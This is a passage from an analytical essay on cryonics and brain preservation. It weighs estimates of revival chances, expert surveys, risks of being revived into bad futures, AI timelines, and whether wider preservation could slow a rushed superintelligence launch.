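Small changes in the guesses compound, as in Carlsmith's tree for AI risk, and more so when the list is long. If each of Kaufman's 31 failures had a 5% chance, success would have a 20% chance. At 10% each it would fall to 4%, and at 15% to 0.6%. Few people can say whether an unfamiliar failure has a 5% or a 15% chance. Kaufman at first gave a 40% chance that his provider would accidentally let him thaw. He cut this to 5% after a reader pointed out that a large frozen mass warms slowly, and that change alone raised his estimated chance of success by more than half.

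A short list of possible failures can instead make the estimate too high, because it leaves out failures that nobody thought of. Kaufman includes an entry for "other" at every stage to account for these, but those entries are guesses about what he failed to imagine.

The conditions are also correlated, because a prosperous, stable world is more likely to keep the storage running, develop the technology and have money to spare for revival. Suppose there is a 40% chance of such a world, and that the three conditions have chances of 90%, 80% and 60% in it, but 30%, 10% and 10% in a troubled world. Someone who estimates each condition separately would get 54%, 38% and 30%, and multiply them to get 6%. The correct figure is 17%, nearly all of it from the prosperous world. Kaufman's method avoids this error in principle, but only if he assumes a healthier world for each successive condition.

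Averaging other people's estimates doesn't settle the question. One spreadsheet that niplav cites has seven estimates, from 0.04% to 29%. Their mean is 10.6%, their median is 6.7%, and their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is 2%. niplav averages a wider set of figures to about 13%, but uses 5% because the people who make such estimates are often sympathetic to cryonics.

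McKenzie, who has studied preservation for years, doubts that anyone can estimate the chance of success. He thinks people can roughly bound the probability of social risks such as collapse, but that nobody knows how to judge whether present methods preserve enough. He therefore sees little use in combining people's guesses. He is right that none of these figures deserves much confidence, but someone deciding whether to pay $80,000 is still implicitly judging whether the chance is above or below about 3%.

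### What neuroscientists and doctors think

Two surveys asked people with relevant training about the technical part. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) contacted both researchers who study how brains store memories and a larger group from a computational neuroscience conference. In late 2024, 312 people responded (12% of the first group and 7% of the second), and 230 finished the survey.

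The main question was how likely it is that a brain "successfully preserved" by the aldehyde-stabilised method would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but most answers clustered around 10% or 75%, so the field seems to be divided. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, but there were only 33 specialists, so the difference could be due to chance.

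Respondents also gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory. The median rose to 62% if scientists had recorded the brain's activity during life. Without recordings, respondents gave emulation almost the same probability as decoding a few memories, which is odd because emulation should need far more information. Some may think that a method either keeps nearly everything or fails. Others may have had no precise view, and one respondent described the subject as "wild speculation".

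The doctors' survey, in October 2025, described a patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest and whose brain was then shown by scans and biopsies to be intact down to the synapses. The doctors estimated how likely it was that the brain still held enough memory and personality that revival "may be technologically possible", however far in the future. Their median estimate was 25.5%. When the same doctors considered the general idea that preservation could allow revival, 28% found it plausible and 47% implausible.

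Both questions assume excellent preservation and leave out storage, the survival of civilisation and anyone's willingness to revive the person, so neither figure is a customer's overall chance of being revived. The two figures also can't be multiplied together, because they are different groups' answers to much the same question.

The doctors were paid members of an online platform and knew from the invitation that the survey was about preservation, so those already interested may have been more likely to answer. The neuroscientists' invitation mentioned only memory. Doctors who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, either because the evidence persuaded them or because enthusiasts read more about it. Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, admits that he wants preservation to work and invites sceptics to repeat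 the study. He also compares the doctors' estimate of 25% with the 22% of patients who survive to hospital admission after resuscitation for cardiac arrest outside hospital. Researchers measured the 22% in patients, while the 25% is a guess about something nobody has done, and he concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

The surveys are good evidence that many experts don't think preservation is absurd. They are much weaker evidence for any particular probability, because neuroscientists and doctors have no experience of predicting revival and nobody can check their answers yet.

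### A slow path and a fast path

The neuroscientists' median date for the first emulation of a human brain was 2125, and they were 90% confident it would happen by 2200. Superintelligence could bring revival much sooner, but only if humanity survives the transition. The following calculation compares the two paths. It assumes an illustrative 0.5% chance each year that storage fails and an ambient existential risk of 0.18% a year, based on Ord's estimate of one in six per century.

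On the slow path, ordinary research produces the means of revival after 150 years, without superintelligence. The chance that both the storage and civilisation last that long is

0.995¹⁵⁰ × 0.9982¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47 × 0.76 ≈ 36%

On the fast path, superintelligence makes revival possible after 15 years, with a transition risk of 20%:

0.995¹⁵ × 0.9982¹⁵ × 0.8 ≈ 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.8 ≈ 72%

The fast path is better for the preserved person until transition risk passes about 60%, because each extra year in storage reduces her remaining chance of revival by about 0.7%. That is far more transition risk than most living people would accept. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

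| Assumption | Slow path | Fast path at 20% transition risk | Transition risk at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 36% | 72% | 60% |
| Storage failure of 0.1% a year | 66% | 77% | 31% |
| Storage failure of 1% a year | 17% | 67% | 80% |
| Ambient risk of 0.077% a year | 42% | 73% | 54% |
| Slow path takes 50 years | 71% | 72% | 21% |

The lower figure for ambient risk excludes AI risk, which Ord's one in six includes, because the fast path already counts it. The length of the slow path matters more. If careful progress could bring revival in 50 years, the preserved person would have almost no reason to prefer the fast path with its 20% transition risk. A reliable storage provider also gives her less reason to hurry, which reduces the conflict between her interests and everyone else's.

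These figures leave out several things that could prevent revival. Disorder far short of extinction can end storage, for example if a war stops deliveries of liquid nitrogen or a financial crash wipes out the fund that pays for them. A rapid transition could cause that kind of disorder even if humanity survives it. If one in four successful transitions destroyed the storage, the 72% would fall to 54%.

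Even if the world survives, the people or machines in charge may decide not to revive anyone. The fast path gives her twice the chance of the slow one, but it loses that advantage if those in charge at the end of it are half as likely to revive her as those at the end of the slow path. On the other hand, the calculation treats every existential catastrophe as the end of her chances, although a tyranny or an indifferent AI might still be able to revive her, whether or not she would welcome it.

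The technical factors greatly lower both figures. Suppose the woman of 70 has a 50% chance of near-ideal preservation, and that such preservation has a 40% chance of keeping enough information. If it does, and she stays preserved and civilisation survives, suppose there is a 70% chance that someone develops the technology and a 50% chance that someone then uses it on her. Her overall chance is about 5% on the fast path, which is above the 3% that Kaufman and Hanson's reasoning requires, and 2.5% on the slow one, which is below it.

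She can affect the first of those factors, though she can't do much about the date of superintelligence. Living near her provider, telling her family and doctors what she wants, and arranging for a team to be present when she dies might raise her chance of near-ideal preservation from 50% to 90%. Her overall chance would then rise to about 9% on the fast path and 4.5% on the slow one.

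## Deciding whether to be preserved when the future may be bad

A chance of revival is worth paying for only if the person would want the life that follows. She might not want it, and she might not be able to end it, though supporters of preservation often assume that she would want it or that she could end her life if she didn't.

### The wager for preservation

Ettinger argued in 1964 that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave". Preserved people might wake to a long and good life, and at worst they stay dead, as they would have anyway. In *Cryonics* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Story calls this the standard argument. It requires a real chance of revival, a cost that is trivial compared with the possible benefit, and a revived life that is no worse than death.

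The bioethicist David Shaw calls his argument for preservation the Cryonic Wager. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he writes that even a slim chance of a few more years is enough, and that living forever would be a bonus. The Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* models the bet on Pascal's argument for believing in God and scores each outcome. Paying for preservation scores +1 if revival works and −0.5 if it fails. Refusing preservation scores −1 if revival would have worked and 0 if it wouldn't have. The totals are +0.5 for preservation and −1 for refusing it.

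Adding them like this treats success and failure as equally likely. If the chance of success is *p*, preservation has the higher expected score only when

*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > −*p*

which is true if *p* is above 20%. At a 5% chance of revival, the wager's own scores favour refusing. But they also make the fee half as bad as revival is good, which few people who hope to live for centuries would accept. If the fee scores −0.01 instead, a chance of about 0.5% is enough.

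Thau (2020) argues in *Cryonics for all?* that if preservation is rational for people who can afford it, a general duty to do good might require the state to subsidise it, encourage it or even make it compulsory. The paper rejects objections based on cost, population and personal autonomy, but takes more seriously the objection that the people who revive the preserved might make them suffer. This objection is strongest against compulsion, which would expose people to a danger they had not accepted.

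### The Trap Objection

An earlier essay in *Cryonics*, Story (2022), defines a trap as a situation in which someone's life has permanently stopped being worth living and she can no longer end it. Some people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease are already in one. Preservation could lead to a trap, while burial or cremation could not if there is no afterlife.

Story gives four examples of how preservation could turn out badly. In the first, preservation damages a woman's brain, and advanced medicine keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia. In the second, she can't adjust to an unfamiliar society, which bans suicide and can enforce the ban. In the third, researchers revive her to learn about the twenty-first century, treat her cruelly and won't let her die because she is such a rare specimen. In the last, a company runs her mind in a virtual world that she finds unbearable, and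 keeps her there because it makes money from the world's inhabitants. If her mind ran at 1,000 times normal speed, 50 years for the company would be 50,000 years for her.

Story dismisses the idea that we live in a simulation whose operators punish cryonics customers, because no evidence supports it. He also gives little weight to a revival that goes wrong and ends after a few painful minutes, since that is nearly the same as never waking. He takes the scenarios involving the researchers and the company more seriously, because intelligent beings already harm others when it is useful to them.

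How much risk of a trap is acceptable depends on how bad the trap would be. Let *p* be the chance of revival and *q* the share of revivals that end in a trap. If a good revived life is worth *G*, a trap does harm *L* and the arrangement costs *C*, preservation is worthwhile when

*p* × [(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*] > *C*

If the cost is small enough to ignore, this becomes

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The chance of revival cancels out because it affects the size of her expected gain or loss, but not whether it is a gain or a loss. The table gives the highest acceptable *q* for each of Story's examples, taken separately, if a good revival brings 1,000 good years. The last length is Story's, and the others are illustrative.

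| Trap | Length | Limit if a bad year cancels one good year | Limit if a bad year cancels ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain damage | 300 years | 77% | 25% |
| A society she can't bear | 1,000 years | 50% | 9% |
| Cruel research | 50 years | 95% | 67% |
| The virtual world | 50,000 years | 2% | 0.2% |

Suppose the woman of 70 has a 5% chance of revival and fears only the virtual world, where each bad year cancels one good one. She values a year at $100,000, so the $80,000 fee is equivalent to 0.8 of a year. If 1% of revivals end in the virtual world, the average revival is worth 990 − 500, or 490 good years. Given her 5% chance of revival and the fee, preservation then gains her about 24 years on average. If 3% end there, the average revival is worth 970 − 1,500, or −530 years, and preservation loses her about 27 years on average.

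Nobody can estimate *q* well enough to distinguish 1% from 3%. The result also depends on counting all 50,000 years in full. Hanson's discount of 2% a year would make the good life and the trap each count as about 50 years, and raise the acceptable share from 2% to 50%. But discounting is a poor reason to ignore pain in the 40,000th year, which would hurt as much as pain in the first.

In a simulation by niplav that allowed revived years to have either positive or negative value, signing up at 20 was worth $18 million on average, but the median result was a loss of about $100,000. The 5th percentile was a loss of $2.15 million, and the 95th was a gain of $58.5 million. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes could reasonably refuse to sign up even though the average is high.

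By the same reasoning, s-risks matter to her personally as well as to the public. A future with suffering on an astronomical scale might include her, and if her mind were software, its owner could copy her thousands of times. For someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, *L* is effectively infinite, and any real chance of such a future rules out preservation. An awkward consequence of this view is that it also counts against staying alive for another ten years, since that carries some risk of seeing such a future too.

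Story's other objection concerns *G*. Living in the distant future would probably change what she wanted as well as what she knew, so she can't judge its value now, just as someone in 400 BCE could not have judged life in a modern American city. niplav answers that people adapt to new countries, and that most go on living after a divorce or losing touch with friends. This is good evidence that many revived people would cope, though no emigrant has had to adjust to a change of several centuries. Story accepts that someone could still rationally choose preservation out of curiosity.

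### Replies, and how far they go

Ettinger's answer was that anyone who disliked the future could kill themselves or "climb back into the freezer". People could do either in a merely disappointing future, but a trap by definition prevents both. Story adds that suicide is hard even for people who are free to attempt it, so a revived person could be miserable for years without being in a trap.

A better reply is that a cruel society would have little reason to revive anyone. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute gave this reply when a customer asked about bad futures, according to *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening*. niplav agrees, because collapse and most other disasters would prevent anyone from developing revival technology. Forced labour is also an unlikely motive, because if emulations were common, employers could copy the most capable workers, whose brains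 would be easier to scan than old, damaged ones.

This reply greatly reduces the danger, but perhaps not enough. Suppose that, of the futures where reviving her is possible, 80% are kind and 20% are cruel. If half of all preserved people are revived in the kind futures and only 5% in the cruel ones, about 2.4% of revivals happen in cruel futures. That is still above the 2% limit for the virtual world. If only 1% are revived in the cruel futures, the share falls to 0.5%, which is acceptable unless suffering counts for several times more than happiness.

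A trap doesn't require cruelty either. niplav imagines an economy run by algorithms, one of which revives people because an old contract requires it, then keeps them alive with nothing to do for as long as it can. The customer who asked Alcor about bad futures feared benevolent revivers more than selfish ones, because benevolent revivers might refuse to let her die for the reasons that many countries now give to terminally ill patients. A virtual world might ban suicide because the ban helps nearly all its residents, but Story points out that revived people could be the exceptions.

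Supporters also reply that a hostile power wouldn't need preserved brains, because it could create new minds or use living ones. This is a good answer to someone worried about the total amount of suffering, since one preserved brain would add little to it. It is less comforting to someone worried about her own suffering, because choosing cremation would keep her from being one of the victims, even if a tyrant tortured newly created minds instead.

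Living people would be in danger too, and any medicine that prolongs life keeps them in danger for longer. Someone who would accept a heart operation at 70, despite a small chance of living to see a terrible future, can't consistently say that any chance of one rules out preservation. But the two choices differ in degree, because the operation is much more likely to succeed, offers extra years in a society she knows, and leaves her able to refuse further treatment.

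The most important difference is that a preserved person can't react to warning signs. If a government began seizing people's brain scans, a living woman could hide, leave the country, join the resistance or, as a last resort, end her life. A preserved woman would depend entirely on other people to act for her. The living might not get much warning, because a superintelligent system would have no reason to announce plans that people could block. But many bad futures would develop over years, through elections, laws and changes of ownership, which would give the living time to act.

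### AI timelines and when to sign up

Early superintelligence would shorten the time a preserved person spends in storage, but a healthy 30-year-old might then never need preservation, because AI could help cure ageing before she gets old. A high risk of extinction from AI makes preservation less useful at any age.

niplav's cost-benefit model puts the end of ageing in 2080. With the standard inputs, signing up immediately is worth about $850,000 to a 20-year-old and $3 million to a 40-year-old. In *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, an online discussion, a participant reran a script with similar assumptions but moved the end of ageing to 2030. The expected value became negative for people of every age, and raising existential risk to 40% before 2035 did not make it positive.

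This makes sense for young people but is harder to explain for old people. Young people would almost certainly live until 2030, so they would have paid for something they didn't use. On niplav's published inputs, and including later extinction risk, preservation is worth roughly $3 million to someone who dies before ageing ends. His mortality formula gives a 70-year-old about a 10% chance of dying within four years, so the expected benefit is around $300,000 and the cost is about $95,000. By this calculation, the value changes from negative to positive at about age 60. Unless the script has changed in some other way, "every age" looks too strong.

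The model also includes the full preservation fee for people who are never preserved. In practice, people can buy term life insurance and cancel it if ageing is cured. Yudkowsky (2008) reports in *You Only Live Twice* that he paid $120 a year for Cryonics Institute membership and $180 for insurance. The calculations in the next table cover one year of membership at a time, using illustrative death rates, Hanson's value of $125,000 for a 5% chance of revival, Alcor's 2016 prices and insurance sold at cost.

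| Age | Chance of dying this year | Value of being signed up | Insurance for the $80,000 fee | Annual dues | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1% | $125 | $80 | $525 | −$480 |
| 50 | 0.5% | $625 | $400 | $525 | −$300 |
| 70 | 2% | $2,500 | $1,600 | $525 | +$375 |

On these figures, the dues outweigh the benefit of joining early, and signing up becomes worthwhile when the yearly chance of death passes about 1.2%, which most people reach in their sixties. For someone who instead values revival at $3 million, signing up is worthwhile at 30. The table leaves out the possibility of bad futures, which would lower the value of signing up at every age.

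People who wait to sign up may lose interest or become uninsurable. If 5% lose interest each year, as niplav assumes, only 36% of those who plan to sign up in 20 years will do so. The customer who wrote to Alcor eventually decided to join without any guarantee about bad futures, but an insurance agent told them that companies would not cover someone receiving disability payments.

The preservation company Nectome paid for a 2026 essay arguing that signing up for preservation makes sense however AI turns out. If AI goes well, preservation could save people who die just before the cures arrive. If progress stalls, the ordinary case for life-saving medicine applies. If AI kills everyone, preservation fails, but so do most other long-term plans. This last point is a weak reason to buy preservation, because a person who expects extinction could spend the money on something she would enjoy now.

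The essay also suggests, as a reason for hope, that an AI that had taken over might keep preserved people as historical records or to trade with aliens, but this is close to Story's example of the valuable specimen. The essay is more persuasive about the near future, where a woman dying this year can't wait for a cure that may be five years away.

### Instructions for revival or destruction

Preserved people cannot react to how the future turns out, so the closest they can come is to leave written instructions. One Alcor member remembered a ten-page form for these, with questions about whether emulation was acceptable and how many other people should have been revived first, and space for further conditions. Alcor told the customer who asked about bad futures that it "cannot guarantee" that anyone will follow members' instructions.

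An instruction not to revive her unless certain conditions are met protects her only if whoever controls her brain follows it, and a cruel reviver would not. An instruction to destroy her brain if things go wrong is stronger, since nobody could revive her afterwards, but someone has to carry it out in time. Another participant in the same discussion recalled that Alcor had refused to thaw members on conditions such as a certain level of AI progress. Nectome would cremate clients if events they had specified in advance took place, according to the essay it paid for. That promise has not yet been tested in a crisis.

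An instruction of this kind will sometimes destroy a brain that would have had a good future. In the earlier example, where 3% of revivals end in the virtual world, suppose the instruction prevents half of these traps but also a tenth of the good revivals. The average value then rises from −530 years to 873 − 750, or +123 years, for each revival that would have happened without the instruction. With the same loss of good revivals, the instruction is worth adding if it prevents more than about 6.5% of the traps, but preservation is better than refusing only if it prevents more than about 42%. The instruction would work mainly against slower dangers, because a superintelligence that took control overnight would give nobody time to act.

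The trigger should be an event that a stranger could recognise, such as a law that removes protection from preserved people, or the transfer of her brain to an owner she has not approved. A condition such as "if society becomes cruel" leaves too much to the judgement of staff she will never meet. She could also set a final date after which the provider must cremate her, and name a trustee outside the company who has a duty to act and the money to go to court. These instructions cannot bind a future government, and a company that expects fees or fame from revivals has a reason to interpret them loosely.

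### Reasons for refusing

A person can refuse preservation without thinking it absurd. *I will not sign up for cryonics* calls it a good idea, affordable at $30 a month, but not worth the expense for a 15% chance. That figure is the top of the range Harris gave, so the case for refusing on these grounds is stronger than presented. The piece also asks what difference it makes whether its writer dies in 60 years or 10,000. As several readers replied, the same argument would make it unimportant whether he dies this afternoon. The argument is poor, but a person who feels that her life is complete and doesn't want another doesn't need a better argument to refuse.

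The money could also do more for others. At $100 for each year of healthy life, $80,000 given to a good health charity buys about 800 years, while a 5% chance of 1,000 years gives an expected 50. Most people don't apply that test to their own medical care, so it isn't an objection to preservation in particular, but it does mean nobody should count the fee as charity. A participant in *This Didn't Have To Happen* also mentions organ donation, which might save several lives and may be incompatible with preservation.

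Preparing for preservation can also take up a dying person's last weeks, which relatives would rather spend at the bedside, and some may find it hard to mourn a person who might come back. Relatives who object can prevent the preservation. A contributor to *PSA*, another online discussion, claims that families often try to stop a preservation that the dead person had already paid for, but he gives no figures.

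### Making the decision

Someone considering preservation should think about the worst futures before spending money to improve the chance of revival. In the worked example, raising that chance from 5% to 9% increases the average gain from 24 years to 43 if 1% of revivals end in the trap. If 3% do, it increases the average loss from 27 years to 49.

She could start by writing down which lives she would rather not wake to, how long they might last and how many good years it would take to make up for a bad one. If the highest chance of a trap she would accept is far below any estimate she could believe, she should refuse, whatever the price. If it isn't, she can compare the cost with her chance of revival and decide what her family would lose. She then needs written confirmation of which instructions the provider would follow and who would take over its duties if it closed. How soon she has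 to do this depends on her age and health.

| Situation | What matters most | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and under about 50 | She may live to see ageing cured | Wait, or buy cheap insurance that she can cancel, and reconsider after any serious diagnosis |
| Healthy and over about 65 | She could easily die before a cure | Decide now, while she can still get insurance |
| Terminally ill | Delay after death could ruin the preservation | Decide within weeks, and only then consider moving near a provider |
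| Early dementia | The disease is destroying what she hopes to keep | Decide while she can still legally consent |

niplav guesses that death from Alzheimer's disease leaves only a fifth of the chance of revival that ideal conditions would give, compared with 85% for heart disease. A person with early dementia therefore has the strongest reason to hurry, but also faces the first of Story's traps if the damage turns out to be irreversible. She could forbid revival until doctors have restored other people with the same disease.

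The woman of 70 should decide now. Preservation is a reasonable gamble if she thinks traps are rare, can spare the $80,000 and finds a provider that will accept an instruction to destroy her brain. If the only provider she can afford would refuse that instruction, she should sign up only if she would take the gamble anyway. She should also tell her children before she signs, because they may have to call the provider when she dies.

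## Judging whether wider preservation would lower existential risk

Brain preservation might matter even to people who never use it. If dying people had a credible way to wait for future medicine, societies would have less reason to rush to build superintelligence for its cures, and a slower transition could be safer. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who worked on the surveys of neuroscientists and doctors, made this argument in an August 2026 essay, *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*. The Cryonics Society, which promotes preservation, calls the essay "speculative commentary, not a research result". That description is fair, but simple arithmetic can test part of the argument.

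### The argument for another way to wait

Some supporters of faster AI development think the number of people who die every day is enough to justify it. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* calls deaths that a slowdown in AI failed to prevent "a form of murder". Zeleznikow-Johnston agrees that large risks can look acceptable when the alternative is certain death, so he wants to make death less certain. People who were confident of being around in 50 years, no matter when superintelligence arrived, would have much less reason to accept a dangerous launch now.

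He also thinks it odd to expect superintelligence to have godlike power over biology but be unable to recover a well-preserved brain. Emulating such a brain looks easier to him than reversing ageing in a living body. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point and advises anyone tempted to gamble everyone's lives on a cure for death to sign up for preservation instead. That advice assumes a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. By her own estimate, a dying woman who puts the risk at 20% would have an 80% chance of survival with an immediate launch, far better than her chance of revival.

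The two beliefs aren't inconsistent, because an ageing body still contains the person's memories, while a brain that decayed for hours before preservation may have lost them, and no amount of intelligence can recover lost information. Someone might also trust the technology but doubt that storage would survive a period of upheaval, or that an emulation would be the same person.

Zeleznikow-Johnston concedes that fear of death probably isn't what motivates the laboratories' leaders. They are middle-aged, with decades left to live, and he finds money and power more plausible motives. But "people are dying" sounds better in public than wanting to control a powerful technology, and he thinks preservation would weaken that excuse.

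Removing an excuse slows a company only if voters or legislators believed it and don't accept another. The US government already has another, that American laboratories must stay ahead of China, and preservation would not change that. Facing death also does not always make people want haste. In a comment on *The costs of caution*, a man who had thought about the question while his wife was dying still favoured caution, even if people like her would not benefit. He is only one person, but Yudkowsky knows of nobody who has asked the sick and dying what risk they would impose on their families.

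### Testing a ten-year delay

Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and waiting ten years would make it safer. Bostrom's simplest timing model assumes one death a year for every 40 people alive, so *e*^(−10/40), or about 78%, of the people now alive would survive the wait. An immediate launch would bring an average of 80% of them into the era that follows, which is more than waiting could, even if it removed the risk entirely.

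Now suppose providers preserve everyone who dies during the wait, and each preserved person has a 25% chance of revival if the launch succeeds. If the risk at launch has fallen to *x*, the delay brings more people through when

(1 − *x*) × (0.779 + 0.221 × 0.25) > 0.80

which is true if *x* is below about 4%. So the delay pays only if ten years of research remove four-fifths of the risk. If fewer people are preserved, the 25% has to be multiplied by the uptake, meaning the share of those dying who are preserved. When uptake times the chance of revival is below about 10%, no gain in safety can repay the delay.

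The table shows how much risk must fall for the delay to be worthwhile. The last column uses a death rate of 0.8% a year, which is close to the worldwide rate.

| Uptake × chance of revival | Risk needed at one death per 40 people a year | Risk needed at 0.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No fall is enough | Below 13% |
| 5% | No fall is enough | Below 14% |
| 10% | Below 0.1% | Below 14% |
| 25% | Below 4% | Below 15% |
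| 50% | Below 10% | Below 17% |

At the actual death rate, preservation makes little difference to whether a delay is worthwhile. About 8% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so without preservation the delay is worthwhile if it reduces risk from 20% to below 13%. Preserving everyone with a 25% chance of revival raises that limit only to 15%. The true limits are somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

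Ten years is also a long time to commit to in advance. A planner might instead be able to launch at any time, with risk falling by a tenth each year. At Bostrom's death rate, the wait that maximizes the number of survivors would then be about five months without preservation, or 2.8 years if everyone is preserved with a 25% chance of revival. Preservation could therefore justify lengthening a short pause even when it can't justify a fixed ten-year delay.

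These calculations count only the people who reach the era after launch. They leave out the years people live during the wait, the quality of their lives, ambient risk and everyone not yet born. If the years before launch count too, and people discount the future by 3% a year, the ten-year delay can be worthwhile without preservation once risk is below about 2%. On the impersonal view, a long delay is usually worthwhile anyway.

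Preservation is therefore most likely to change the minds of people who care mainly about those now alive and don't discount the future much. Even they would not wait forever, because, as Bostrom points out, people who had stopped dying could still want a launch eventually if life afterwards would be much better.

### How far uptake falls short

With a 25% chance of revival, reaching the 10% threshold would require preserving about 38% of the people who die. Only a few thousand people have arranged to be preserved, fewer than one in a million of those alive. *Brain preservation to prevent involuntary death* (McKenzie, 2022) cites one survey in which about 6% had already decided they wanted cryonics, and another in which about 20% could imagine choosing preservation. If all of that 20% were preserved, uptake times the chance of revival would be 5%, half the threshold.

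The 25% is much too high for ordinary deaths, because it is the doctors' estimate for an ideal case. The woman of 70 had about a 5% chance on the fast path, or 6% if the launch is known to succeed. At 6%, preserving everyone would not be enough to justify the ten-year delay. The arrangements that raised her overall chance to 9% would give her 11% after a successful launch. If everybody had that chance, the delay would be worthwhile only if the risk fell below about 0.5%.

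Preserving 38% of the world's dead would mean about 24 million procedures a year. At $10,000 each, they would cost $240 billion a year. McKenzie later estimated $1,500 for the cheapest method, which stores the brain in liquid: $1,000 for the procedure, $300 for storage and $200 to invest for the eventual revival. Even at that price, the total would be $36 billion a year. Zeleznikow-Johnston suggests that a negligible fraction of the money going to the leading AI companies could help slow the race. That fraction might pay for the research, but not for a service on this scale.

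Governments could pay for preservation. Thau discusses the philosopher Allen Buchanan's view that states may have a right or even a duty to promote enhancements that greatly increase wellbeing. But there are obstacles besides money. A participant in one online discussion recalled a lottery for a free Alcor membership whose winner never finished signing up. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that preservation has been good enough for decades, yet hardly anyone has chosen it. He expects the social obstacles to be formidable, partly because a preserved person leaves behind the life she knows.

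Belief in preservation could spread faster than its use, because a 40-year-old voter can feel less urgency without signing up if she trusts that good preservation will be available when she needs it. Zeleznikow-Johnston reports that researchers working on the problem expect to decode a memory from a preserved brain within five years. Success would probably persuade more people than another survey, though it might come after the decision it was meant to influence. If superintelligence is two or three years away, preservation is very unlikely to slow it, but if it is several decades away, both the science and public opinion would have time to change.

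### Whether people who expect to return take more care

Preservation might also reduce risk by giving people a personal reason to care about the distant future. A 5% chance of 1,000 more years gives the woman of 70 an average of 50 years after revival, on top of perhaps 15 now. But if she discounts later years at Hanson's rate of 2% a year, that chance is worth only about two and a half years to her.

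A larger stake also gives her little selfish reason to pay for prevention. If she expects 50 more years and can lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, she gains about a second and a half of life on average. She would do better to let others pay. Her stake could still affect how she votes, since voting takes little effort, and enough votes could change how cautious a government is.

There is very little evidence for this effect. Some people who have signed up claim that being less afraid of death helps them think clearly about the future, because they no longer need to believe that a singularity will arrive in their lifetimes. If that is true, preservation could reduce wishful thinking about AI as well as impatience. But people who choose to sign up may already be unusually interested in the future.

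The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* lists social benefits among its five defences of the practice. McKenzie finds it plausible that people with more at stake would behave better, but expects complicated side effects and doesn't count the possible improvement as a reason to fund preservation.

Global life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900, yet governments have not obviously become more careful about the next century. This is only a rough comparison with preservation, because much of the increase came from saving children, so adults' expectations of how long they would live rose by less. A better test would be to hold a lottery for free preservation among several thousand applicants, then compare how winners and losers voted, saved and gave to charity. Until someone runs such a test, this effect deserves little weight in an estimate of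 existential risk.

### How preservation could make the future more dangerous

If millions of people were preserved, their relatives and storage providers would have a reason to press for brain emulation. Researchers might then build emulations before anyone had decided what rights these minds should have. A laboratory that could copy an emulated AI researcher thousands of times could also start an intelligence explosion. This danger would be greatest if preservation slowed AI, because researchers would then have more time to develop emulation first.

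Campaigns for preservation could also make people more impatient. If the campaigns teach people to see every death as an avoidable disaster, people might sign up, or they might want AI companies to hurry. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people trust preservation more than they trust promises of early cures.

Preserved people also have a reason to want an earlier launch, since storage can fail. With the earlier figures for storage failure and ambient risk, a preserved person loses about 0.7% of her remaining chance of revival each year. If safety research cuts transition risk by a tenth each year, she should want a launch once that risk falls to about 6%. Under the same assumption, an average person in Bostrom's model would launch at 19%, and someone with 15 years left would launch at 38%. So a preserved person should be more patient than most living people, though she would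 still choose a fairly dangerous launch over never having one. If storage failed at 2% a year instead of 0.5%, her limit would rise to about 17%, close to the average person's 19%.

The preservation field is too small to draw much talent from other work. McKenzie estimated in 2022 that fewer than ten people worldwide were doing full-time research on structural preservation to prevent involuntary death, and that fewer than 50 worked full-time on preserving people. A larger field would mostly need neuroscientists and surgeons, few of whom would otherwise work on AI safety. Competition for funding is a greater concern, because the same donors often support both causes, and money spent on preservation could have paid for direct work on existential risk.

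### What preservation costs as a charity

McKenzie measures the direct benefit in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. He assumes that preservation costs about $10,000 and that a revived person gains 10,000 good years. A QALY would then cost $1 if revival were certain and $100 if its chance were 1%. The latter is about the same as his figure for malaria nets, which is based on an estimate that $3,500 buys 35 QALYs.

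The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Except for his figure for nets, the rows below the first two are illustrative variations on his calculation.

| Use of the money | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Preservation at $10,000, revival certain, 10,000 good years | $1 |
| The same with a 1% chance of revival | $100 |
| A 5% chance | $20 |
| A 1% chance, but only 1,000 good years | $1,000 |
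| A 1% chance, with an $80,000 fee | $800 |
| Malaria nets, 35 years gained | $100 |
| Malaria nets, if each child saved also has a 10% chance of 10,000 more years | $3.40 |

The last row shows why McKenzie's comparison understates the value of nets. If future medicine could give a preserved person thousands of years, it could do the same for a child whom a net saves today, provided she lives long enough to receive it. McKenzie counts those extra years for the preserved person but not for the child. If the child has a 10% chance of getting them, nets are about 30 times as cost-effective as preservation with a 1% chance of revival.

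Counting lives instead of years also favours malaria work. McKenzie estimates that preservation costs $15,000 per life saved, assuming $1,500 for liquid storage and a 10% chance of revival. His figure for antimalarial medicine is about $3,000, which preservation would match only if the chance of revival were 50%. He calls his estimate highly speculative, and he disclosed when he published it that he works for a preservation provider. Both of his calculations also assume that revived people have good lives. If they could be trapped in bad lives for thousands of years, the expected benefit could be negative.

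### Whether new people could replace the preserved

Another objection is that a future society able to revive people could also create as many new people as its resources allowed. If it were already supporting as many people as it could, each revival would leave room for one fewer new person. Preservation would then change who lived without increasing the number of good lives. On an impersonal view that adds up welfare, most of the 10,000 QALYs would therefore not count as a gain.

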